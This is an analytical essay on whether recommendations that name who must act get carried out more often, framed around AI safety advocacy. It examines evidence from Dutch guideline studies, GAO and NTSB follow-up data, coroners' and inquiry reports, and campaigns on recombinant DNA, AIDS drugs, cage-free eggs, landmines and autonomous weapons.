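Public concern about AI can grow without a named actor, and people can worry about AI without wanting any particular official to act. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 percent mentioned AI.

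The will to act belongs to particular people, so the advocates who call it the bottleneck want to persuade somewhere between 100 and 1,000 decision-makers. They also keep track of individual politicians. By one count, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7 percent, had publicly discussed either AI that matches people across most tasks or the loss of human control over AI. Only about three were counted as being at a more advanced stage, and those mentioned had introduced bills. A campaign like this has chosen whom to persuade, even if the reports it hands out name nobody.

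Political will can form before there is an organization to do the work. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded. Eisenhower still made clear who should act. He asked "the governments principally involved" to contribute nuclear material to the new agency, and those governments knew he meant them because very few countries had any.

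Some advocates expect an AI disaster or near miss to be enough to create the will to act. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that such an event will change minds only if people already accept what it would prove, recognize it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. The next step will be less obvious if nobody has worked out who should take it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that raising awareness without concrete proposals can backfire, because alarmed people may join the race and found new AI companies. Both arguments are reasons to decide who should act before the will exists, though neither person has tested whether this makes action more likely.

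Officials' replies to a recommendation could help distinguish between the two explanations. If an official agrees with the recommendation but says another department is responsible, it was addressed to the wrong department or to none in particular. If an official accepts that the job belongs to their department but still declines, they may lack the will, the money or the legal power, and a written reason would help show which.

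## What recommendation systems show about naming the actor

Medicine, government auditing and accident investigation have records of what happened to some of their recommendations. These records are the nearest available evidence on whether naming the actor raises uptake in AI safety. Most of them cover only one of three steps (whether a recommendation was answered, accepted or carried out), and the rate can be high at one step but low at the next.

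### Vague and clear advice to Dutch doctors

The largest comparison of vague and clear advice comes from general practice in the Netherlands. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examined 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines on problems such as sore throats, ankle injuries and high blood pressure. For three months, 61 general practitioners filled in a form after every consultation covered by one of the guidelines, which produced 12,880 decisions to compare with the advice.

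Four of the researchers independently judged whether each recommendation was, for example, vague or controversial. The doctors followed the guidelines in 61 percent of decisions, but the rate varied widely with the type of advice.

| Feature of the recommendation | Decisions that followed it, if it had the feature | Decisions that followed it, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
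| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

In this study, a precise recommendation gave detailed advice on what to do, in which situation and for which patients. The Dutch College of General Practitioners wrote all 47 recommendations for general practitioners, so even the vaguest ones left no doubt about who should act. The 31-point gap between vague and clear advice is therefore evidence for specifying the action and the conditions, but it can't show what naming the actor would add.

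The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the total of 12,880 decisions makes it look. Each recommendation came up in about 274 decisions on average, so the 2,280 decisions about vague advice probably involve only about eight recommendations. If doctors disliked one or two of those for some other reason, the 36 percent figure could be misleading. The four judges agreed only moderately about which recommendations had which features. It is also harder to tell whether a doctor has followed vague advice, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

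Doctors followed controversial advice as rarely as vague advice. Grol and colleagues found that vagueness, controversy and a required change of routine had mostly separate effects, but together explained only 17 percent of the variation in whether doctors complied. They cautioned that their results could not establish causes, and called for controlled trials comparing different kinds of recommendation. They did not give a compliance rate for advice that was both vague and controversial, so their results can't be used to test Matland's prediction that clarity helps less when people object to a policy.

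A follow-up published in 2003 used a larger Dutch audit covering 200 general practitioners and 96 recommendations. It compared recommendations that doctors followed at least 70 percent of the time with those they followed no more than 60 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of the well-followed recommendations required new skills, against 22 percent of the others. The well-followed ones were also less often part of a complex decision tree (12 percent against 25), more often fitted doctors' existing values (87 percent against 76) and more often had evidence behind them (47 percent against 31). Vagueness was not among the main differences the researchers reported. The comparison left out recommendations followed between 60 and 70 percent of the time, which makes the differences look larger than they would across all 96.

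### Trials that may or may not say who acted

Researchers could also study the question by comparing programmes that told staff exactly who had to act with programmes that didn't. Health researchers have taken a first step: they used the AACTT scheme, which has a field for the actor, to check how fully published trials describe the behaviour they tried to change.

A 2025 review of 204 trials found that most reported the action and the actor reasonably well, but only in general terms, such as "nurses". Few specified how often or for how long staff should act. *Specifying behavioural and strategy components of de-implementation efforts targeting low-value prescribing practices* (Dunsmore, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found reporting less satisfactory in 11 hospital trials that aimed to reduce unnecessary or inappropriate prescribing. Every trial reported the action, but many were vague about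 the actor or the timing. One of the better descriptions listed 90 nurses, 11 medical officers and 29 clinical officers who provided care for children.

Neither review tested whether trials with a well-described actor changed behaviour more than the others. The comparison would be difficult because the reviewers could see only what researchers had published. A hospital may have told each nurse exactly what to do even if the published article doesn't mention it, and a programme may have confused the people in it even if the article describes it precisely.

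### Federal agencies and Congress

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tracks individual recommendations much better. It addresses each one to a federal agency or to Congress, and calls those addressed to Congress "matters for congressional consideration". GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives the status of 2,148 recommendations and matters issued since 2011 on saving money and reducing duplication between programmes.

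| Status in March 2026 | Addressed to agencies | Addressed to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 1,475 (74%) | 63 (43%) |
| Partly addressed | 114 (6%) | 10 (7%) |
| Not addressed | 414 (21%) | 72 (50%) |
| Total | 2,003 | 145 |

These totals leave out 165 recommendations and matters that GAO closed because circumstances had changed. Agencies have a higher rate than Congress however those 165 are split between the two. If all 165 had been addressed to agencies, the agencies would still have carried out 68 percent. If all had been addressed to Congress, its rate would fall from 43 to 20 percent.

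The gap between recommendations to agencies and those to Congress is 31 percentage points, as large as the gap between vague and clear advice in the Dutch study. Naming cannot explain it, because both groups of recommendations name who must act. One likely cause is that Congress needs more approvals to act, which Pressman and Wildavsky call clearance points. The head of an agency can often change a procedure without asking anyone outside it, but a law has to pass both chambers and then usually needs the president's signature. Congress is also made up of 535 legislators, each of whom can wait for somebody else to write the bill.

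Another difference is that federal law requires the head of an agency to tell congressional committees in writing, within 180 days of a GAO report, what the agency has done about the report's recommendations. Congress has no similar duty to respond to GAO's recommendations. The two percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from this duty and how much from the difficulty of passing laws.

GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of the more than 1,150 matters GAO has put to Congress since 2000 have closed. This figure makes Congress look much better than a more careful count would, partly because GAO closes matters that events have made irrelevant as well as those Congress has carried out. It also covers more subjects and includes matters from before 2011, which Congress has had longer to deal with. Over about a year ending in April 2026, Congress fully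 addressed 11 matters, and 277 remained open.

Members of Congress had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of those 277 matters. A bill shows only that at least one member has taken up the idea. For example, GAO suggested that Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, should pay the same for an office visit in a hospital department as in a doctor's office. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would save $156.9 billion over ten years. Members have introduced a bill, but the matter is still open. Hospitals would lose much of that money, so they have a reason to oppose the change, however clearly GAO says who should make it.

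Difficulty doesn't explain every delay. In the oldest open matter, from 2001, GAO asks Congress only to consider commissioning a panel to study how the government should organize food safety. GAO found no bill on it in the current Congress or the one before. Congress acts on other matters after a very long wait. In January 2008 GAO suggested that Congress make the health department review certain Medicaid experiments more carefully, so that they would not raise federal spending. Congress passed a law doing so in July 2025. The law assigns one official, the Chief Actuary of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, to certify the experiments' effect on the budget.

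### How agencies respond over time

Agencies also need time to carry out recommendations. GAO generally checks on its recommendations to agencies at least once a year, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. It now measures how many have been carried out after five years instead of four, which gives agencies another year. By January 2026, agencies across the government had carried out 77 percent of the recommendations from five years earlier, according to Legis1 (2026).

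Agencies differ widely around this average. Legis1 also reports that NASA, the space agency, made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO considered priorities. HSToday's *GAO* (2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations in May 2025 and had carried out five by July 2026. GAO dropped two that were no longer valid and added seven, so the department had 39 again. These figures are not comparable with the 77 percent, because priority lists contain only unfinished work and so leave out anything an agency dealt with quickly. But they do show that a named agency can fail to act on an important recommendation even when an auditor keeps asking about it.

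One recent GAO recommendation addresses something close to the problem of several capable actors with no division of work. In April 2025, GAO reported that 13 agencies were working against consumer scams, with overlapping efforts and no national strategy. It recommended that the Federal Bureau of Investigation lead the development of a strategy, rather than telling all 13 to cooperate. It also named two other agencies for the bureau to work with on improving the data. GAO's May 2026 report still listed the strategy as something the bureau should do, so naming a leader had not been enough to get it done within a year.

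GAO's experience is relevant to AI because it makes recommendations about the government's own use of the technology. In its review of the 2026 fiscal year, GAO (2026) reports that federal agencies acted on recommendations to improve their oversight and management of AI. These recommendations ask agencies to change their own practices. An agency told to make a private company test its models may first need new powers from Congress, so the outcome could easily be closer to the 43 percent than to the 74 percent.

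### A duty to respond

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its advice. It sends each recommendation to a particular recipient, such as a regulator, an airline or a manufacturer. If the recipient is the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation and railway regulators, the law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable if it agrees or reasons if it refuses. This deadline doesn't apply to private companies.

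The NTSB has long reported that more than 80 percent of its recommendations led to favourable action. This figure measures the last step, action, but the board's labels make it easy to confuse with earlier steps. "Open, acceptable response" means that the board is satisfied with what the recipient plans to do, though the work is unfinished. "Closed, acceptable alternate action" means that the recipient did something else that the board considered good enough. In both labels, "acceptable" is the board's judgement of the recipient's conduct and does not mean that the recipient accepted the recommendation.

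A good reply does not guarantee quick action either. After a train collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began urging the Federal Railroad Administration to study automatic controls that could stop a train when its driver made a mistake. The board pressed for such systems for decades, but most railways did not install them. In 2008 a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and Congress then passed a law requiring the controls on many lines. The railways finished the work at the end of 2020, after Congress had extended the original deadline. The recommendation had a capable addressee for most of that time. The 2008 law added a legal duty for the railways, which the Federal Railroad Administration could enforce with fines.

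In England and Wales, if an investigation into a death reveals a risk that others will die in a similar way, the coroner must send a report to whoever may have the power to reduce that risk, such as a hospital, a government department or a private company. The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows more time. The reply must either set out what the recipient has done or plans to do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing.

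These reports are almost the reverse of an actorless recommendation, because the coroner names the addressee and describes the danger but is not supposed to prescribe a remedy. A coroner might tell a hospital that its staff missed a dangerous combination of medicines, and leave the hospital to decide whether it needs new software, more pharmacists or better training. This is sensible, since the coroner knows how one person died but may not know how best to run a hospital. But leaving out the remedy also makes the reports harder to track, because nobody can check whether a hospital has carried out a recommendation that doesn't specify an action.

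Even the first step, a reply, often leaves no public record. In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, Harrison France and colleagues (2023) examined about 700 coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022 and found that just over half of the expected replies were missing from the official website. Some replies may not have reached the website, so the true response rate was probably higher. But coroners can't penalize recipients who ignore the deadline, and a published reply may promise only to "review" a policy. The count of published replies doesn't show how many recipients agreed with the coroner or kept their promises.

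Before July 2008, a coroner could write to an organization about a danger, but the organization had no legal duty to reply. Coroners named the recipient both before and after the change, so comparing letters from the two periods would show what a duty to reply adds to naming the recipient, provided enough of the older letters and their answers survive.

### Public inquiries

British public inquiries investigate disasters and scandals, often for years, and end with recommendations to ministers and other bodies. The government sets up many of them under the Inquiries Act 2005, which doesn't oblige ministers to respond to the recommendations. In practice the government usually responds and often accepts much of what an inquiry proposes.

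The record becomes poor at the last step, implementation. In *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024), a House of Lords committee concluded that governments had too often failed to carry out recommendations they had accepted, and that this made disasters more likely to recur. It blamed inadequate monitoring and proposed a parliamentary committee to follow up inquiries' recommendations. The National Audit Office had found in 2018 that nobody in central government had overall responsibility for tracking whether departments acted on these recommendations. *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017), by Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries since 1990.

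Like GAO, inquiries often name who should act, such as a minister or a department. The main difference is that an inquiry normally closes once it has published its report, so the people who wrote the recommendations are no longer there to follow them up, while GAO's staff are still there a year later. A think tank that publishes a report on AI safety and moves on to the next one is in much the same position as an inquiry, even if it names an actor in every recommendation.

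The table puts these systems side by side. A dash marks a step for which the counts above give no figure.

| System | Duty to reply | Answered | Accepted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, to agencies | 180 days | – | – | 74% |
| GAO, to Congress | none | – | – | 43% |
| NTSB | 90 days, Secretary of Transportation only | – | – | over 80%, including acceptable alternatives |
| Coroners (deaths involving medicines) | 56 days | just under half of expected replies published | – | – |
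| British public inquiries | none in the 2005 Act | – | – | no central record |

The acceptance column is empty, so readers can't tell an addressee who rejects 20 percent of recommendations from one who accepts them all but forgets 20 percent. The two need different treatment, but their figures in the last column would be identical.

### What comes with a name

None of these systems has a comparison group of recommendations that don't say who must act. GAO's 74 percent would be evidence that naming the actor helps only if agencies carried out a smaller share of similar recommendations that named nobody, and GAO doesn't write recommendations of that kind.

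Comparing GAO with think-tank reports would not solve the problem, because GAO's recommendations have several other advantages, any of which could explain a high rate. GAO investigates an agency before advising it and normally lets the agency comment on a draft, so GAO's staff can learn what the agency can do. The agency has a deadline for its reply, and GAO checks its progress each year. The agency also knows that GAO reports to Congress, which controls the agency's budget.

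The kind of request matters too. As an invented example, suppose that people carry out 80 percent of easy recommendations and 30 percent of hard ones, and that naming the actor makes no difference to either. It is easier to name an actor for an easy task, so let 90 percent of the recommendations with a named actor be easy, and only 30 percent of the others. The overall rates are then:

Named: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

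Not named: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

The result is a 30-point gap, about as large as those in the Dutch and American figures, even though naming an actor had no effect. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing only recommendations of similar difficulty. But someone would have to judge the difficulty of each one without knowing its outcome, and the comparison would still not account for authors who named someone they already knew was willing to act.

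A comparison can also make naming the actor look less useful than it is. An author may name a particular body because it has ignored politer and vaguer requests. The named recommendations would then go to the most reluctant bodies.

### What a clean test would look like

Recommendations that name an actor usually differ from others in other ways too, so only random assignment would isolate the effect of the name. Researchers could write two versions of each recommendation, identical except that one names the body that should act, and toss a coin to decide which to send. The same people would receive both kinds, with the same evidence and the same amount of follow-up. A separate coin toss could decide whether to include a reply deadline, which would show how much the name and the deadline each contribute.

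The researchers would have to record all three steps, and the last would take the most work. If a recommendation names nobody, they have no addressee to ask, so they would need to find out whether anyone had done the job. Otherwise they would count a task as a failure even if an agency had quietly taken it on, and naming an actor would look more effective than it is.

A test of this kind would have to be fairly large. If recipients carried out 40 percent of recommendations that don't name an actor and 50 percent of those that do, a study would need about 385 recommendations of each type for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1²). If naming the actor had an effect as large as the whole gap between vague and clear advice in the Dutch study, about 40 of each type would be enough. Both numbers would be higher if several recommendations came from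 the same report or went to the same recipient.

No published trial appears to have measured how naming the actor alone affects the share of policy recommendations that people carry out. The closest research is in medicine. A 2011 review, *How can we improve guideline use?*, searched for research on which features of guidelines encourage doctors to use them. Of 1,348 articles, 18 qualified, and only one of those was a randomized trial. Many of the others asked doctors and other experts which features they preferred, which is weaker evidence than observing what doctors do.

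Two experiments have tested specific wording. Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2000), in *Are Nonspecific Practice Guidelines Potentially Harmful?*, randomly gave doctors a specific guideline on testing patients with back pain, a vague one or none, and asked how they would handle a set of written cases. Only the specific guideline brought the doctors' choices closer to what was appropriate. As in the Dutch study, though, the readers were always the people who had to act. Susan Michie and Kathryn Lester (2005), in *Words matter*, rewrote part of a guideline on schizophrenia in plain English so that it stated more precisely who should do what, and when. People who used mental health services reported stronger intentions to act on the new version than the original. But the rewrite changed several things at once, and the researchers measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out.

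An audit office would be well placed to run a better test. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in the 2026 fiscal year and already checks what happens to them. It could hardly issue recommendations with no addressee, since agencies are supposed to answer for what it finds. But it could randomly address some to a whole department and others to a particular office inside it, keeping everything else the same. This would test a smaller change than adding an addressee where there was none, but anyone writing an AI safety report faces the same choice when they could name either "the Department of Commerce" or the bureau within it that would do the work.

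## Campaigns that named who had to act

Most people who write about AI safety lack the official status of auditors and accident investigators. They are more like campaigners, whom nobody has to answer and who must either persuade those they address or make them worse off for refusing. Biologists worried about gene splicing, AIDS activists, and opponents of battery cages and landmines all named who should act, and all got at least part of what they wanted. Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons also named who should act, but after 13 years they have only an agreement to start drafting.

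### Four requests in one letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. About 140 of them met in New Hampshire in the summer of 1973 and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* adds that the meeting's co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the Academy's president. The Academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, whose committee published its advice in *Science* in July 1974.

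The committee worried about *E. coli*, the bacterium in which researchers copied the new DNA, because it commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) made four recommendations, but only two specified who should act.

| Request | Who should act | By when | What followed |
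|---|---|---|---|
| Put off two types of experiment | Scientists throughout the world | At once, until the risks were clearer or researchers could contain them | Scientists generally complied |
| Weigh other experiments with animal DNA carefully | Nobody named | No date | Nobody could check |
| Consider setting up an advisory committee | The director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Immediately | A committee in October 1974 and guidelines in July 1976 |
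| Hold an international meeting | Nobody named | Early 1975 | A meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 |

Berg and colleagues addressed a whole group, "scientists throughout the world", but each scientist could put off the experiments without anyone else's agreement. The experiments were also defined narrowly enough for a researcher to tell whether a planned one counted. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics that their strain did not already have. There was no penalty for going ahead, but only "several groups" were planning such work, so colleagues would probably have noticed a laboratory that did. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique and were giving up the same experiments.

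The NIH director could set up a committee without a new law. The NIH also paid for much of America's biomedical research, so it could require the laboratories it funded to follow the guidelines. The director who received the request in 1974 left before the guidelines appeared, but Berg and colleagues had addressed it to whoever held the office, and the next director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines.

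The international meeting took place on time even though the letter did not specify who should convene it, so a recommendation does not always have to name its actor to be carried out. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* lists the organizers as Berg, Singer and Richard Roblin. Berg and Roblin had signed the letter. Leaving out the actor may do little harm when the authors are ready to do the work themselves.

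The meeting brought together about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. Most of the experiments had therefore stopped for only about seven months. Berg and colleagues had admitted that they were acting on a potential rather than a demonstrated danger, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Those terms were probably easier to accept for a pause that had a way to end than they would have been for a permanent ban.

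### AIDS activists and the drug regulator

In 1988 people with HIV had one obvious treatment, the drug AZT, which many could not tolerate. On 11 October, members of ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and allied groups gathered at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in Rockville, Maryland, and shut the agency down for the day. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reports 1,000 demonstrators, and the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* reports about 1,500.

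The activists targeted the FDA instead of demanding that "the government" end the epidemic because, as one of them told The Nation, the agency could meet many of their demands immediately under existing laws and regulations. If that was right, the FDA could act on those demands without waiting for Congress, avoiding many of the approvals a new law would have needed.

Their demands were technical. They wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, once studies had shown that the drugs were safe and should in theory work. They also wanted an end to double-blind placebo trials, in which some patients receive a dummy treatment and neither the patients nor their doctors know who they are. Researchers would instead compare each new drug with an existing or experimental one. Demonstrators prepared with a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval procedures, according to WETA's *In 1988,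 ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

Refusing would have meant more protests and bad press. The day before the demonstration, ACT UP had held a mock trial of people it accused of impeding the AIDS movement. Its members also went to the homes and offices of powerful people. *Thirty Years Later, AIDS Activists Who ‘Seized Control’ Discuss Their Legacy* (King, 2018) suggests that the activists were not the only ones who were afraid. Frank Young was the FDA's commissioner at the time.

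Ten days after the protest, the FDA published rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage trials, without waiting for the large final ones. The agency had almost certainly begun writing the rules before the protest. In August, Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led a task force on cutting regulation, had asked the FDA for faster procedures. ACT UP had been protesting since 1987 and may have influenced his request. Still, the activists were pushing an agency whose political superiors already wanted some of the same changes.

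By the end of 1992 the FDA could also approve drugs on early signs of benefit, such as blood test results, and allow some patients who couldn't join trials to get experimental drugs. But it never abandoned placebo trials. The activists had named one agency with the power to meet most of their demands, and it met the demands about speed.

Some AIDS activists later thought the FDA could move too fast. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the agency to require a larger trial before approving the drug saquinavir. They feared that doctors would otherwise have too little evidence of whether it kept people alive. The fact that a recommendation was adopted therefore can't show that it was right.

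### Companies that promised cage-free eggs

Battery cages are wire cages that leave a hen too little room to spread her wings. Campaigners against them mostly target companies that buy eggs, such as supermarkets, restaurant chains, hotels and food manufacturers. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that egg producers rarely change their housing unless buyers require it. A single multinational also buys from many farms.

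The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, offers companies a model pledge in *CAGE-FREE IS THE NEW STANDARD*. The pledge covers every location and every kind of egg, sets a final deadline and an interim target, and commits the company to publishing its progress each year.

Advocates usually start with talks. If those fail, they may turn to protests or shaming in the media, which usually produces a commitment, according to The Humane League. If a company then backs out, campaigners can target it again. In September 2026 The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* invited the public to write to executives at six brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, and demand that they restore their pledges.

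Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, looked at the timing of American pledges in 2018. Many large companies had made theirs right after campaigns that targeted them, often in joint announcements with the campaigners, and few pledges came without campaigns. Faunalytics cautions that case studies like this can't prove cause and effect.

*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that by June 2025 over 2,700 companies worldwide had made cage-free egg pledges and more than 1,400 had fulfilled them, including McDonald's, Starbucks and Costco. Bollard and Buckland worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded campaigns for such pledges. By July 2025, companies had met 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), written for The Humane League.

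Companies did much worse on the pledges due in 2025, which numbered more than 1,000, about 40 percent of the total. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of pledges due in 2025 or earlier, compared with 93 percent of those due in 2024. If the 93 percent covers every deadline before 2025, the rate for 2025 alone was much lower than 64 percent. With equal numbers due before 2025 and in 2025, it would be 35 percent, because 93 and 35 average 64. With three earlier pledges for every two due in 2025, it would be about 20 percent.

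This pattern would appear if companies kept easy promises early and left hard ones until later, or if they needed a few more years. Leading US restaurants and convenience stores that finished took more than six and a half years on average. Many companies had chosen their deadlines under pressure from campaigners, or to match a common target date, without realistically estimating how long the change would take.

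The record in China is also poor. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies that promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not delivered them.

### Checking the promises

Advocates count a pledge as fulfilled once a company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. They check this by reading the company's website and reports, asking suppliers, or using outside audits. The quality of the evidence therefore varies, and many checks depend on what the company chooses to publish. The fulfilment rate also weights every company equally, so a small hotel group that keeps its pledge offsets a supermarket chain that breaks one.

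Campaigners publish the names of companies that fail as well as those that succeed. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, a Humane League release carried by Ohlemeier (2026), credits Hershey with using only cage-free eggs since 2022. It also lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which missed their 2025 deadlines, removed their policies and stopped reporting. Both companies that missed their deadlines had named themselves in their pledges, so confusion about who should act can't explain their failure.

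Companies can still lose little by breaking a voluntary promise. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, a large American supermarket chain, missed its 2025 deadline to sell only cage-free eggs. Bollard and Buckland point out that Kroger already sold only cage-free eggs in the seven states whose laws required it. Its pledge covered every state, but it stopped selling caged eggs only where the law made it do so.

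The laws affected prices too. In June 2025 Target's cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen in Chicago, $1.70 more than its cheapest caged eggs. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as its cheapest caged eggs in Chicago. Cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen, so Bollard and Buckland suspect that supermarkets earn a larger margin on cage-free eggs wherever they can sell both kinds. That weakens the companies' argument that families can't afford the change.

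States can also delay their laws. After egg prices rose, Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days and Arizona postponed its own by seven years. Consumers may be able to enforce some promises instead. According to Silicon Canals, an animal protection group sued Aldi in Washington in March 2026 for marketing its eggs as 100 percent cage-free by 2025 while still buying eggs from caged hens.

Despite the broken pledges, Bollard and Buckland's figures show that about 45 percent of American hens were cage-free by mid-2025, up from around 13 percent a decade earlier. Some of that rise would have happened without pledges, because of state laws or consumer demand. In *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*, Rethink Priorities tried to isolate the pledges' effect with data from 44 countries over 13 years. Each additional pledge in a country raised the share of hens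 in cage-free housing by 0.035 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, the 16 pledges that Canadian companies made in 2017 would raise Canada's share by 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

The study compares countries and years with many pledges to those with few, so it is fairer than a list of successful campaigns. The researchers adjusted for legislation and bird flu. Pledges can increase cage-free housing, but companies may also find it easier to pledge where cage-free eggs are already common. Rethink Priorities tested for this feedback, using pressure campaigns to help separate the two effects. The two researchers, who planned the study while at The Humane League's research arm, have "moderate confidence" in the result. But the study measured the effect of pledges, and every pledge comes from a named company, so it doesn't test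 what the same companies would have done if campaigners had asked only for "an end to cages".

### A treaty without the largest powers

In 1992 six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They wanted governments to stop using, making, storing and trading anti-personnel mines, which can remain dangerous for decades after a war. The campaign addressed governments as a group, but each government controlled its own army and could destroy its own mines.

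Governments first took up landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to tighter restrictions but not to a ban. That October, Canada hosted a conference of governments more sympathetic to a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of them by inviting everyone back to Ottawa to sign one by December 1997.

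This gave campaigners a named convener and a date 14 months away. It also meant that no single government could block the treaty, because the final negotiations in Oslo, in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. The United States declined to sign, and 122 countries signed without it in December.

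The treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten to clear its minefields, although members could ask for more time to clear them. Members had to report each year, and the campaign began publishing its own annual survey of compliance. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Most governments would have faced only some embarrassment for refusing to join. Photographs of injured civilians, Princess Diana's visit to an Angolan minefield in January 1997 and the Nobel Peace Prize that the campaign won that October all made refusing more embarrassing. But joining was also easy for many governments, because they had few mines or did not expect to need them.

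The treaty changed a great deal in countries that accepted it, but most of the countries with the strongest military reasons to keep mines stayed out, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined but left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again as fighting grew in countries such as Syria.

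### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wanted governments to agree on binding rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without a person's decision. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the subject, so campaigners knew whom to address. They also had a deadline, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations toward an agreement by 2026.

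Before the conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) says existing material could be a basis for a future agreement. The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that most governments favoured binding rules, but those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

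The governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describes it as another two years of talks after Russia blocked formal negotiations. These descriptions are compatible because governments can now draft a text but have not promised to be bound by it.

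The main obstacle was the consensus rule, which lets any one of the convention's 128 members block a decision. If each member had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would block it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, the same proposal would be almost certain to pass.

In practice, the members' decisions are not independent, and most are predictable. A few military powers want freedom to develop these weapons and had the same reason to object in each round of talks, so Bowen's advice to ask again works much less well. Naming "states" also did not identify the few whose agreement was missing, although everyone at the talks knew who they were.

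Campaigners could seek a separate treaty outside the convention, as the landmine campaign did. The idea would have support, since 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and three voted against. But a ban on mines could do some good without the largest armies, because many smaller armies had mines to give up. Fewer countries can build advanced autonomous weapons, so a treaty without those countries would at first mostly bind governments with little to give up. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has this weakness, since 122 countries voted to adopt it but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

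A treaty that the military powers reject might still discourage them from making or using the weapons. Other countries could refuse to buy or host them, and public opinion could turn against their use. Campaigners could instead stay in the convention and accept weaker rules that the powers would sign. Even if they have clearly named who must act, they still have to judge which option would protect more people.

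### Failures with clear targets

Famous campaigns that named who had to act and succeeded are easy to find, but they are no evidence that naming an actor helped if most failed campaigns also named one. Failed campaigns are harder to find because fewer people write about them.

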